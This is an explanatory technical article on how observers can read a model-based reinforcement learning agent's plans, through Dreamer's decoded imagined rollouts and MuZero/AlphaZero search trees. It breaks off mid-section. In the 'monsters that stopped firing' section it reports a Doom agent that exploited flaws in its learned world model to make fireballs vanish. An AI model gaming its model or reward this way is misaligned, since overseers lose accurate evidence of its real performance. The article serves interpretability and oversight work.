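# Reading a model-based agent's plans from its decoded imagination and its search tree

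## What is a model-based agent, and what does it give an observer to read?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly perceives its situation and takes an action. A model-based agent also has a model of its environment, usually a set of neural networks, that predicts what an action will lead to. These predictions are stored as numbers, but an observer can read them by turning the predicted situations into pictures or by inspecting the search tree, the branching record of action sequences that a planning algorithm tried. Either method shows something of what the agent expects, where "expects" means only that its model predicts it.

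### Policy, reward and value

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical *reward*. The agent receives a reward at every step, which measures how well things just went, such as points scored or a game won. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent perceives to an action. The *value* of a state is the total reward that will follow from it, and the agent's prediction of that total is its *value estimate*. Reward and value often differ. A chess player who gives up a queen to force mate gets no reward for that move, but the resulting position has a very high value.

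Most agents count later rewards for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, the total from step $t$ onwards is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.997$, a common choice for video games, a reward 100 steps away counts about 74 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away about 5 per cent as much.

An agent can learn to collect reward with or without a model, and so can a person. *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025), a psychological study of how people switch between the two, gives the example of the trip to work. Someone who takes the same road every morning because it has always worked is making a model-free choice, while someone who hears of a traffic jam and plans a detour is using a model, a map of which road leads where. The habit takes almost no thought but adapts slowly, since the driver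 may have to sit in the jam several times before changing roads. Planning takes more effort but lets the driver respond to the news immediately. A passenger can also look at the planner's map and see the route before the car turns, but can learn the habitual driver's route only by watching the turns.

A *model-free agent* acts from a learned policy or value function and has no explicit model of what its actions lead to. A *model-based agent* has or learns such a model and uses it in training, in acting, or in both. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the model helps to select the next action, from background planning, in which the model only helps to improve the policy. Many agents do both.

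The learned networks that predict future states and rewards are the agent's *world model*. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry working models of the physical world in their minds. It also says that researchers have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Reading a plan requires an explicit world model, which Oh (2026) defines in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* as one with a transition function that a person can query directly, action by action. Oh describes the world models of large language models as implicit, because their predictive knowledge is spread through their internal representations and they have no separate part that one could run forward.

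According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even an explicit model only needs to predict the information that matters for decisions. Two well-known designs, Dreamer and MuZero, differ in whether that information includes what the world looks like, and this difference determines how much an observer can see.

### Dreamer

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, introduced Dreamer as an agent that learns its behaviour inside its own world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, which handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration and learned to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples. Its world model has six parts:

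$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Recurrent state:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{Encoder:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{Dynamics predictor:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{Decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{Reward head:}\quad & \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)\\
\text{Continuation head:}\quad & \hat c_t \sim p(\hat c_t \mid h_t, z_t)
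\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the image and $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. A hat marks a prediction, and $\sim$ means that the program samples from the probabilities a network outputs.

The recurrent state $h$ is a running memory that the program computes from the previous $h$, the previous $z$ and the last action. It can therefore hold information about things the current image doesn't show, such as a ball that has just rolled behind a wall. The stochastic state $z$ describes the present moment as a list of discrete variables. Together, $h$ and $z$ make up the *latent state*, the world model's summary of the situation as a vector of numbers. The *encoder* computes $z$ from the current image and $h$, while the dynamics predictor predicts $z$ from $h$ alone. The *decoder* turns a latent state back into an image. The reward head predicts the reward, and the continuation head predicts whether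 the episode continues or ends. The function $f$ and the dynamics predictor together form a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next latent state from the present one and an action.

Two networks each produce a $z$ for the same moment, and an observer has to distinguish their outputs. The encoder uses the current image, and a latent state that contains its $z$ is a *posterior state*. The dynamics predictor works without the image, and a latent state that contains its $\hat z$ is a *prior state*. Suppose the agent is about to open a door in an unfamiliar maze. A good prior spreads its probability over several possible rooms, and a sample from it picks one. Once the image of the room arrives, the posterior can concentrate on the actual room.

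Training pulls the two together. It minimises a weighted sum of three error scores, or losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}$$

The prediction loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ covers the decoded image, the reward and the continuation signal. The dynamics loss and the representation loss both measure how far the prior distribution lies from the posterior one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions. The dynamics loss moves the dynamics predictor towards the encoder. The representation loss, at a tenth of the weight, moves the encoder towards the predictor, which makes the latent states easier to forecast. Since the encoder could also make them easy to forecast by recording nothing, Hafner and colleagues switch both losses off whenever the mismatch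 falls below a small threshold (1 nat, or about 1.44 bits). The prediction loss then keeps image content in the latent state.

The decoder is useful mainly during training. When the same team blocked different learning signals in turn, Dreamer's performance depended mostly on image reconstruction and much less on predicting rewards and values. This helps an observer, because training pushes the latent states to hold what the image contains, and the agent comes with a network that can turn those states back into images. The agent itself never takes the decoded images as input. Hafner and colleagues point out that the image-predicting part of the original Dreamer serves only to provide a learning signal.

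Behaviour comes from two further networks, which take the latent state as their input. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* predicts the total future reward that the actor will collect from a given state, and its average prediction is the value estimate. Both learn from *imagined rollouts*, sequences of latent states that the dynamics model predicts without seeing new observations. Oh gives the procedure as a short loop:

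1. Encode the present image, which yields a posterior state.
2. Sample an action from the actor.
3. Update the memory $h$ with the current state and the action.
4. Sample the next $z$ from the dynamics predictor, which yields a prior state.
5. Go back to step 2.

An observer can run the decoder after step 4 to get a picture. Dreamer doesn't use the decoder when it learns from these rollouts, which, according to the 2019 paper, lets it predict thousands of them in parallel. In the third version, a rollout covers 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards beyond them. When that version acts in the real environment, it samples an action directly from the actor, without lookahead, so the future that an observer decodes may not have influenced the choice.

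Newer versions use different components for largely the same roles. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which uses a tokenizer to compress video frames and restore them. The tokenizer is trained first and then frozen. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, replaces the recurrent memory and predicts the compressed frames from earlier ones and the actions. An observer can still decode these predictions and watch them.

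### MuZero

MuZero leaves out the decoder. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it as a successor to AlphaZero, a program that played board games at superhuman strength by searching ahead with the exact rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero without knowing the rules and set a new record on 57 Atari video games. It has three networks:

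$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Representation:}\quad & s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t)\\
\text{Dynamics:}\quad & r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)\\
\text{Prediction:}\quad & p^k, v^k = f(s^k)
\end{aligned}
$$

The representation network serves as the encoder, turning the observations $o$ so far into a latent state $s^0$, which MuZero papers call the hidden state. (Here $h$ names a function, not Dreamer's memory.) The dynamics network takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The prediction network takes a latent state and outputs a policy $p$ (a probability for each action) and a value estimate $v$. The superscript $k$ counts hypothetical steps into the future.

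In training, the program applies the dynamics network to five steps of actions from recorded play and compares the outputs with three targets at each step. The predicted reward should match the reward received. The predicted policy should match the improved policy that a search produced at that point. The predicted value should match the final result in a board game, or in Atari the next several rewards plus a value estimate from a later search. The loss does not compare the latent state with an image or a board. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the latent state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it", and the networks may represent a position in whatever way helps to predict rewards, values and policies. A detail that affects none of these can disappear from the latent state without worsening the training score.

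### One simulation of tree search

MuZero chooses its actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a new *search tree* for each decision. The root of the tree is the current latent state. Each branch is an action, and each further node is the latent state that the dynamics network predicts after that action. The search repeats a four-step routine, called a *simulation*, 800 times per move in the board games and 50 times in Atari.

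In the **select** step, the search starts at the root and follows branches down the tree. At each node, it chooses an action using a formula that favours actions that have done well so far, actions that the policy network rates highly, and actions that the search has seldom tried. It stops when it chooses an action that leads to a node not yet in the tree.

**Expand.** The dynamics network computes the reward and the next latent state for that action, and the search adds that state to the tree as a node.

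**Evaluate.** The prediction network outputs a policy and a value estimate for the new node. The policy guides which actions the search tries from that node on later visits. The search uses the value estimate instead of playing the game out to its end.

In the **backup** step, the search updates every action on the path, working back from the end of the path to the root. For each action, it adds the predicted rewards from that action onward to the value estimate at the end of the path. It includes this total in the action's average and raises the action's *visit count*, the number of times the search has taken that action, by one. For example, suppose an action has three visits and an average of 3. A fourth simulation takes it, predicts a reward of 1, and ends at a node with a value estimate of 4. Without discounting, the new total is 5, so the average rises to (3 × 3 + 5) / 4 = 3.5 and the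 visit count becomes 4.

The search runs more simulations through actions it rates highly, so the visit counts at the root show how it ranks the available actions. MuZero samples its real action in proportion to these counts. Following the most visited action at each node gives the *principal variation*, the search's main line of play.

### What an observer can read, and why one would want to

An observer of a Dreamer-type agent can read its imagined rollouts as sequences of predicted frames, along with the reward the model predicts at each step and the point at which it predicts the episode will end. An observer of a MuZero-type agent can read its search tree, which shows the actions the search considered, how often it visited each one, the value it assigned to them, and the line it ranked highest. The tree keeps the rejected alternatives, whereas each rollout follows a single sampled course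 of events. However, MuZero's nodes are vectors that training never tied to an image. Researchers who want to know what such a vector contains have to train a decoder or a *probe*, a small model that reads out one fact such as the position of a ball.

An observer who can read an agent's forecasts can sometimes catch a mistake before the agent acts on it. If a delivery robot's model predicts an empty corridor where a child is standing, someone who sees the prediction can stop the robot, whereas someone reading a log of its actions would find the mistake only afterwards. Forecasts also help to locate a fault when different faults cause the same behaviour but need very different repairs. A robot that drives into a closed door may have a model that predicted an open one, or a model that predicted the collision and a reward function that didn't penalize it.

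Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, add a reason that concerns people who cannot retrain the agent. A reinforcement learning agent's decision may depend at least as much on what it expects as on what it currently perceives, so the visible scene alone often fails to explain the decision. In their example, a robot's behaviour depends on the colour of a pallet, but its user has not noticed this. If the user sees a picture of the scene in which the robot would have behaved as they hoped, they can tell that the colour matters and swap the pallet without modifying the network.

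## How is an imagined rollout turned into pictures, and what do they show?

An imagined rollout is easy to turn into pictures because a Dreamer-type agent already contains most of the networks needed, but it is harder to know what a given picture is evidence of.

### The procedure

1. Encode a few real frames, together with the actions that accompanied them. This gives a posterior state. Hafner and colleagues use five frames in their published examples. One frame is often too few, because a still image doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
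2. Stop feeding in observations.
3. Let the actor choose an action from the current latent state.
4. Run the dynamics model forward one step, which gives a prior state.
5. Decode that state into an image. Apply the reward head, the continuation head and the critic to the same state, and print the predicted reward, continuation probability and value beside the frame.
6. Go back to step 3 until the rollout reaches the chosen length.

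It helps to decode the context frames too and compare them with the originals. The decoded frames come from posterior states, so any difference is a loss in encoding or decoding, not a forecasting error. The observer should also mark where the context ends, because the last context picture and the first predicted one usually look alike, even though only the context picture uses a camera image from its own time step.

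A decoder will produce a picture from any latent state, including one that comes after the agent has probably died. The chance that the episode lasts to a given step is the product of the continuation probabilities up to that step. If the continuation head gives 0.9 at each of 15 steps, that chance is about 21 per cent, so the fifteenth picture deserves little weight. In tasks that can end early, Hafner and colleagues weighted the imagined rewards by this running product when they trained the first Dreamer.

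A common variant, *open-loop prediction*, replaces step 3 with actions from a recording. It tests the model without showing the agent's plan, because the actor didn't choose the actions. But a real video exists for comparison, so the observer can stack the real frames, the predicted frames and the difference between them in three rows. When the actor chooses the actions, no such video exists unless the agent then carries them out.

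### Why one rollout is not enough

Steps 3 and 4 both involve sampling, so two rollouts from the same starting point can differ. If a model gives a 10 per cent chance that a monster will fire during the rollout, a single rollout will usually show no shot. The chance that $n$ independent rollouts all show no shot is $0.9^n$, so an observer needs 29 rollouts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Averaging the pictures is not a substitute for looking at separate rollouts, because the average can show a scene that the model never predicted. If a fireball goes left in half the rollouts and right in the other half, the average frame contains two faint fireballs.

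Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, addressed the same problem in an early agent of this type. Their recurrent network outputs a mixture of several bell curves for the next latent state instead of a single best guess. They explain that separate peaks suit random, all-or-nothing events, such as whether a monster shoots or stays put. A *temperature* setting controls how random the sampling is. At a low temperature, the samples cluster around the most likely outcome, and the less likely futures don't appear in the pictures.

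The observer can also find out where the variation comes from by holding the actions fixed and resampling only the latent states. If the outcomes still differ, there is uncertainty in the model's predictions about the world. If they differ only when the actor resamples its actions, the variation comes from the policy, which spreads probability over several actions.

Two details of Dreamer's design affect the count. In DreamerV3, the dynamics predictor and the actor both draw from a mixture of 99 per cent network output and 1 per cent uniform noise, which Hafner and colleagues added to keep training stable. A bizarre frame in one of a hundred rollouts may therefore be an artefact of that noise, while a bizarre event in thirty of them is probably a real prediction. Dreamer 4 generates only one rollout from each starting context in training, to keep the data varied, so an observer who wants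 to see the range of futures for one situation has to generate more.

### Three kinds of decoder

How far a picture can be trusted depends on how someone trained the decoder.

In the standard Dreamer arrangement, the decoder is trained with the world model, so the image error also shapes the latent states. *MuDreamer* (2024) notes that all information about the observations must then pass through the model's hidden state. If the decoded door is open exactly when the real door is open, the latent state must carry the door's position, because the decoder has no other source for it.

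That argument only works for things that vary. If every training image has the same grey wall, the decoder can store the wall in its weights and produce it from any latent state. Small objects also tend to be reconstructed poorly because they contribute few pixels to the error. *FOCUS*, a study of world models for robot manipulation, found that Dreamer's reconstructions turned small, low-contrast objects into a "cloudy presence".

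A program can train a decoder to draw pictures from a world model's latent states without changing those states. It does this by blocking gradients at the latent state. Gradients are the signals that training sends backwards through a network to adjust it. Researchers can then use the pictures to test what information the world model holds when it wasn't trained to hold pictures.

Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, used such a decoder on a Dreamer variant that learns without reconstructing images. One network turns each image into a vector $u_t$, and a second tries to predict that vector from the recurrent memory alone. In place of the image error, training minimises

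$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDP}} = -\sum_t \cos(u_t, \hat u_t),$$

where the cosine is 1 when the predicted vector $\hat u_t$ points in the same direction as the real one. On Crafter, a lightweight game modelled on *Minecraft*, this agent scored 16.2 per cent, against 14.5 for the standard Dreamer. The difference is within the spread between runs, and the standard Dreamer collected somewhat more total reward (11.7 against 9.8). With neither the image error nor the new objective, the score fell to 3.2.

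So an agent can do about as well on Crafter when its decoder contributes nothing to its training. Hauri and Zenke trained their decoder only for visualisation. Earlier agents trained without reconstruction did much worse on Crafter, which gave designers a practical reason to keep the decoder. If designers no longer have that reason, observers will more often have to train their own decoders.

A clear picture from a gradient-blocked decoder shows that the information was recoverable from the latent state, but not that the policy uses it. A picture may be blurred because the latent state lacks the detail or because the decoder is too small or undertrained to extract it. One check is to train a larger decoder on the same latent states. If a missing object then appears, either the latent state already contained information about it or the larger decoder has learned to guess it from its surroundings.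 Moving the object somewhere unusual will distinguish these two explanations.

Some world models predict the features of an existing vision network, and a separately built decoder turns those features into images. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to help a robot choose between actions. Its world model predicts the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, for 13 candidate action sequences. A frozen decoder turns each predicted future into images, and a separate value model scores how much progress the images show toward completing the instruction. The robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

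Because the value model takes images, the team could use it to score both real clips and imagined versions of the same clips. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.66 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79). The comparison is useful because it tests whether the decoded futures keep what matters for scoring them, not just whether they look good. But the scores on imagined clips account for only about 44 per cent of the variation in the scores on real ones, which would be weak support for trusting any single picture. Cui and colleagues argue that the correlation is enough for ranking candidates, and their robot's success rate with unfamiliar objects did rise from 23.75 to 66.25 per cent.

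A separately built decoder can also be *generative*. A diffusion model, for example, starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible image that fits the latent state. The resulting pictures look better but are more likely to mislead an observer. Where the latent state leaves a detail open, a plain decoder trained on squared error tends to produce a blur, because the average of the possibilities has the lowest expected error. The blur shows the observer that something is missing, whereas a generative decoder fills the gap with one sharp possibility. One safeguard is to decode the same latent state several times with different noise, since any detail that changes from picture to picture came from the decoder.

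A related failure appears in Oasis, a generative world model of *Minecraft* that Hafner and colleagues compared with Dreamer 4. When a player tried to build something and had placed only a few blocks, Oasis generated large structures that the player had not built. The team calls this "autocompletion". The case is only an analogy, because Oasis is a whole world model and not a decoder attached to another model's latent states. But the invented buildings looked ordinary for *Minecraft*, so a viewer could not have told from the picture alone that they were invented.

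Dreamer 4 falls between these kinds. The image error shapes its compressed frames but never corrects the dynamics model's forecasts, because Hafner and colleagues freeze the tokenizer before training that model. While training the tokenizer, they also hide up to 90 per cent of the image patches and train it to reconstruct the full image. They found that this made generated videos more spatially consistent. It presumably also makes the tokenizer better at filling in information it did not receive.

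### The part of the plan that has no picture

Even a perfect decoder shows only the steps that the model rolls out. DreamerV3 rolls out only a small part of the future that the agent's training takes into account.

Hafner and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.997, and their 16-step rollouts contain 15 rewards, because the last state contributes only its value estimate. The earlier preprint, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, accordingly lists an imagination horizon of 15. Suppose that the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The rewards in the pictured part add up to

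$$\sum_{k=0}^{14} 0.997^k = \frac{1 - 0.997^{15}}{1 - 0.997} \approx 14.7,$$

while the total is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.997^k = \frac{1}{1 - 0.997} \approx 333.$$

The pictures therefore cover about 4.4 per cent of the agent's predicted return. The rest comes from the value estimate at the end of the rollout, which is a single number with no picture.

Predicted rewards make up an even smaller share of the target that trains the critic. Dreamer blends value estimates into this target at every step, not only at the end of the rollout, using a weight $\lambda = 0.95$. Each predicted reward then counts for $(0.997 \times 0.95)^k$ instead of $0.997^k$, so the 15 rewards contribute about 10.5 out of 333, or 3.2 per cent.

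That share assumes a constant reward, and it changes a great deal with the task. If an agent is about to win a game in the next ten steps, the pictures may contain nearly everything that matters. *Minecraft* is close to the opposite case. The agent acts 20 times a second, so 15 steps last three quarters of a second, in an episode of up to half an hour. Apart from tiny amounts for health, it gets a reward only when it first obtains each of 12 items on the way to a diamond. Nearly all of its imagined rollouts will contain none of these item rewards. An observer might watch the agent walk towards a cave and see a high value estimate, but no picture would show whether the value comes from iron, coal or an error in the critic.

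The observer can run the model for more steps than training did. With the same constant reward, 45 steps would cover 12.6 per cent of the total, and covering half would take 231. But each predicted state is the input for the next, so errors can build up. Cui and colleagues found that error gradually increased with rollout length, even over their short horizons.

The critic predicts a probability distribution over future reward, and the value estimate is only its average, so an observer can learn more by plotting the full distribution. An average of 150 might come from a distribution with one peak near 150 or from one with peaks near 0 and 300. The plot would show that the second is a gamble, but not which events would lead to the high or low reward.

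### The monsters that stopped firing

The best-known discovery from watching a learned model is a failure that the agent's score would have hidden. Ha and Schmidhuber used a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player must dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

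They first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and used them to train two networks. One compressed each frame, and the other, a recurrent network, predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside this predicted game, which they call a dream. The controller didn't need images, but the frame decoder turned the compressed frames back into pictures so people could watch.

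In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all during some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the agent moved in a way that made it disappear. Nothing like this is possible in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that the exploit was easier because the controller could access the recurrent network's hidden states, so it was in effect reading the game engine's memory as well as the screen. They report noticing the behaviour but don't say how often it occurred.

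A separate problem appeared when they lowered the temperature to 0.1. The monsters then failed to fire *whatever the agent did*, because the model never jumped to the outcome in which a fireball forms. Here the controller had nothing to exploit. The model had simply lost the danger, and almost any policy would have looked brilliant in it. The effect of temperature shows up clearly in the scores, where each real score is an average over 100 episodes:

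| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A policy that acts at random scores 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the agents with near-perfect dream scores had learned nothing useful. Anyone choosing agents by dream score alone would have picked the wrong ones. Someone watching a few minutes of the dream at temperature 0.1 would have noticed that the monsters never attack, without running the real game. They could also tell the two failures apart by running a random policy in the dream. If the monsters fire at the random policy but not at the trained one, the trained policy is exploiting the model.

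Adding randomness to the dream made the exploits harder to find, but too much made the dream too hard to learn from. The agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real environment than in its dream.

The same experiment also shows why an agent shouldn't be judged by how accurate its pictures are. The decoded frames often had the wrong number of monsters, but the policy still transferred to the real game. An observer needs to know the task to see why the missing fireballs made transfer fail when this error didn't.

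### What the Dreamer papers' own videos establish

The pictures in the Dreamer papers are mostly open-loop predictions. For DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images from a video it had not seen in training, along with all the recorded actions, and had it predict the next 45 frames. They show predictions for a maze and a four-legged robot in the main paper, and for *Minecraft* in the supplementary figures. They claim that the model "learns an understanding of the underlying structure of each environment".

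The videos are persuasive evidence that the latent states can carry a scene forward for 45 steps, three times the length of a training rollout. But they are only a handful of examples with no error measure, and the paper doesn't present them as a measure of accuracy. They also don't show the agent's plans, because the actions came from a recording. A mismatch with the real video isn't always a fault in the model. When the camera turns a corner into an unseen part of the maze, the model has no information about what is there, so the best one sample can show is a plausible corridor that may not match the real one.

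In the Dreamer 4 paper, Hafner and colleagues decoded the rollouts in which the agent trained, so the pictures follow the actor's own choices. They also gave a human player a starting frame and a task, such as building a wall or riding a boat, to complete inside the model with a mouse and keyboard. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, 5 in the larger version of Oasis, and none in another model, Lucid. This is a much tougher test than replaying a recording, because the player can try things and notice when the world stops responding properly. An observer who suspects a fault in an agent's model could run the same test.

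The paper also measures the quality of the predicted video. To test how well the predictions follow the actions, which they must do if a rollout is to represent a plan, the team compared 16 predicted steps with real video. A model trained with the player's actions for only 100 of 2,541 hours of video got 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions on one standard measure of image similarity, and all of the benefit on another. Design changes also improved the model's Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how closely generated videos resemble real ones as a group, from 306 to 57. A low distance means that the videos look like *Minecraft*, but it doesn't show whether any one of them predicted what happened next.

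The agent's performance is indirect evidence that its imagined sequences had a good deal in common with the game. Practice inside the model raised the share of real episodes in which the agent made an iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent. On the project page, Hafner and colleagues also say that the reward model accurately recognises success in imagined scenes. They illustrate this with videos but don't give an error rate there, which anyone who prints predicted rewards beside the frames would want.

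A world model's imagined videos may drift towards success, whatever the agent does, if the model learns mainly from successful play or receives information about the agent's task. Hafner and colleagues train the dynamics on ordinary play rather than selected successes to avoid "optimistic generations". They also let the task description influence the predicted frames only through the agent's actions. An observer of another system should check whether its designers did the same before treating an imagined success as a forecast.

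The paper describes the model as "far from a full clone of the game". Items in the inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time, which is a problem because progress in the game depends on holding the right tool. The model's memory covers 9.6 seconds, several times more than that of earlier *Minecraft* models, but a player who looks away from a chest for longer than that may turn back to find something else in its place.

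## How is a search tree read when the rules are known?

Because AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of the game, each node in its search tree is a real position, which an observer can set up on a board without a decoder. Even after a line of twenty moves, the position is exact, whereas errors can build up over a long imagined rollout. The tree can still be misleading if the network evaluates a position incorrectly or the search barely explored the move that mattered.

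### Prior, visits and value

Besides the visit count, the program stores two numbers for every legal move at a node. The *prior* is the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search. The *mean value* is the average that the backup step updates whenever a simulation takes the move. In the example below, a mean value of 0 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win for the player choosing the move. Many programs instead use a scale from −1 to 1 and reverse the sign between the two players, so an observer has to check which player a value refers to.

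At each node, the search takes the move with the highest score under a rule that Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, write out in full:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the mean value, $P$ the prior and $N$ the visit count, while the constant $c$ controls how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. Suppose that $c = 1.25$ and that the root has three moves and 100 visits in total:

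| Move | Prior | Visits | Mean value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.141 | 0.661 |
| B | 0.1 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.648 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.208 | 0.658 |

The bonus for A, for example, is 1.25 × 0.8 × 10 / 71. The next simulation goes to A. Move C scores almost as high despite having the lowest value, because it has very few visits. If the mean values stayed the same, the second simulation would also go to A and the third to C.

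The score only steers the search. Like MuZero, AlphaZero then samples its real move according to the visit counts. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) notes that AlphaZero may first sharpen the probabilities in favour of the most visited move. So A, the most visited move, is the most likely choice even though B has the higher value, and a program that always takes the most visited move will play A.

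This happens because visit counts mix habit with judgement. The prior is a habit from training, fixed before the search has looked ahead from this position, while the mean values are what the search found when it did. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the shares of visits approximately solve an optimisation problem. They come close to the shares $\bar\pi$ that maximise

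$$\sum_a \bar\pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P \,\|\, \bar\pi\big),$$

where $N$ is the total number of visits and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first part rewards high values, and the second penalises departures from the prior. The penalty weakens as the search goes on. Frankston and Howard derive the solution,

$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{P(a)}{u - Q(a)},$$

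in which $u$ is whatever number makes the shares add up to 1. For the root above, $u$ is about 0.658 and the shares are 72, 22 and 6 per cent, close to the actual 70, 25 and 5.

The formula also shows how much A's lead depends on the length of the search. If the mean values didn't change, B would overtake A after about 500 visits and would have about 87 per cent of the total after 10,000 visits. An observer should therefore check how many simulations the program ran before inferring much from the most visited move.

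Dividing each move's share of the visits by its prior removes most of the prior's influence. The ratio is 0.875 for A, 2.5 for B and 0.5 for C. In the formula, it depends only on the mean value, so it shows which moves the search promoted and which it demoted. Here the search strongly promoted B and demoted A and C. The selection scores don't show this, because the search keeps pushing them towards the same number. The three in the table differ by only 0.013.

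### Reading the lines

The principal variation starts with the move that the program favours and continues with the opponent's expected reply. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, explain that a program trained by self-play models the opponent's moves with its own policy network. The expected reply is therefore roughly what the program would play from the other side of the board, rather than a forecast about the particular opponent. If the opponent plays something else, the observer can look up that move's visit count to see how thoroughly the program had considered it.

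The later moves of a principal variation are based on far fewer simulations than the first. If each move in the line gets 70 per cent of the visits of the one before, a search of 800 simulations has about 23 visits left after ten moves. The last few moves in a long line may therefore just follow the prior.

Rejected alternatives can show why the program avoided an obvious move. The observer follows the most visited replies below that move until the value drops, and the position there usually shows what is wrong with the move, such as a lost piece. This is more reliable than reading the mean value at the root, because an average responds slowly. If the first 15 simulations of a move return 0.7 and the next 5 return 0.1 because the search has found a strong reply, the mean is still 0.55, despite good evidence that the move loses. The observer also needs to save the tree before the program moves,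 because AlphaZero then keeps only the part below the move it played, according to *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025). That part retains its visit counts, so the next root may have a few hundred visits before the new search begins.

Branches with few visits are the easiest to misread. A move that the search has never tried may have a mean value of zero, but in Frankston and Howard's description this is only the program's initial value. Move C's value of 0.45 comes from just five simulations. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) treats each value as a sample average and uses visit counts to estimate its uncertainty. If the simulations were independent and equally noisy, C's value would be $\sqrt{70/5}$, or about 3.7, times as uncertain as A's. But they aren't really independent, because the same network evaluates all the positions and may repeat the same mistake.

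A search normally visits even a terrible move a few times, so a few visits don't show that it rates the move highly. Frankston and Howard ran the selection rule on two slot machines that pay +1 or −1, one of which wins 60 per cent of the time and the other 40. The search never stops trying the worse machine, but that machine's share of the visits shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If a question depends on a branch with few visits, the observer can run more simulations there. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) does this when the existing tree has too little evidence for an answer.

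During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of the search tree so that it tries different moves. If a strange move has a high prior at the root in a training game, the noise may be the cause.

### Programs that count visits differently

All of this assumes AlphaZero's selection rule. Danihelka and colleagues replaced that rule at the root in two programs, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, because it can fail to improve the policy when there are few simulations. In their example, three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A program that uses its only two simulations on the moves with the highest priors misses the good move and gets 0, whereas picking at random according to the priors would average 0.2. In Go on a small board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2.

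The new programs draw a random shortlist of moves, favouring those with high priors. In each round, the program gives every remaining move the same number of visits, then drops the worse half. It repeats this until one move is left, and plays it. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to chemical engineering, includes a schedule for 200 simulations. Sixteen moves get 3 visits each, the best eight get 6 more, the best four get another 12, and the last two get another 28.

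Both finalists therefore end with 49 visits, and the counts can't show which one won. A count of 9 means only that the move went out in the second round. To explain the choice, an observer needs the score that decides each round, which is the sum of three terms:

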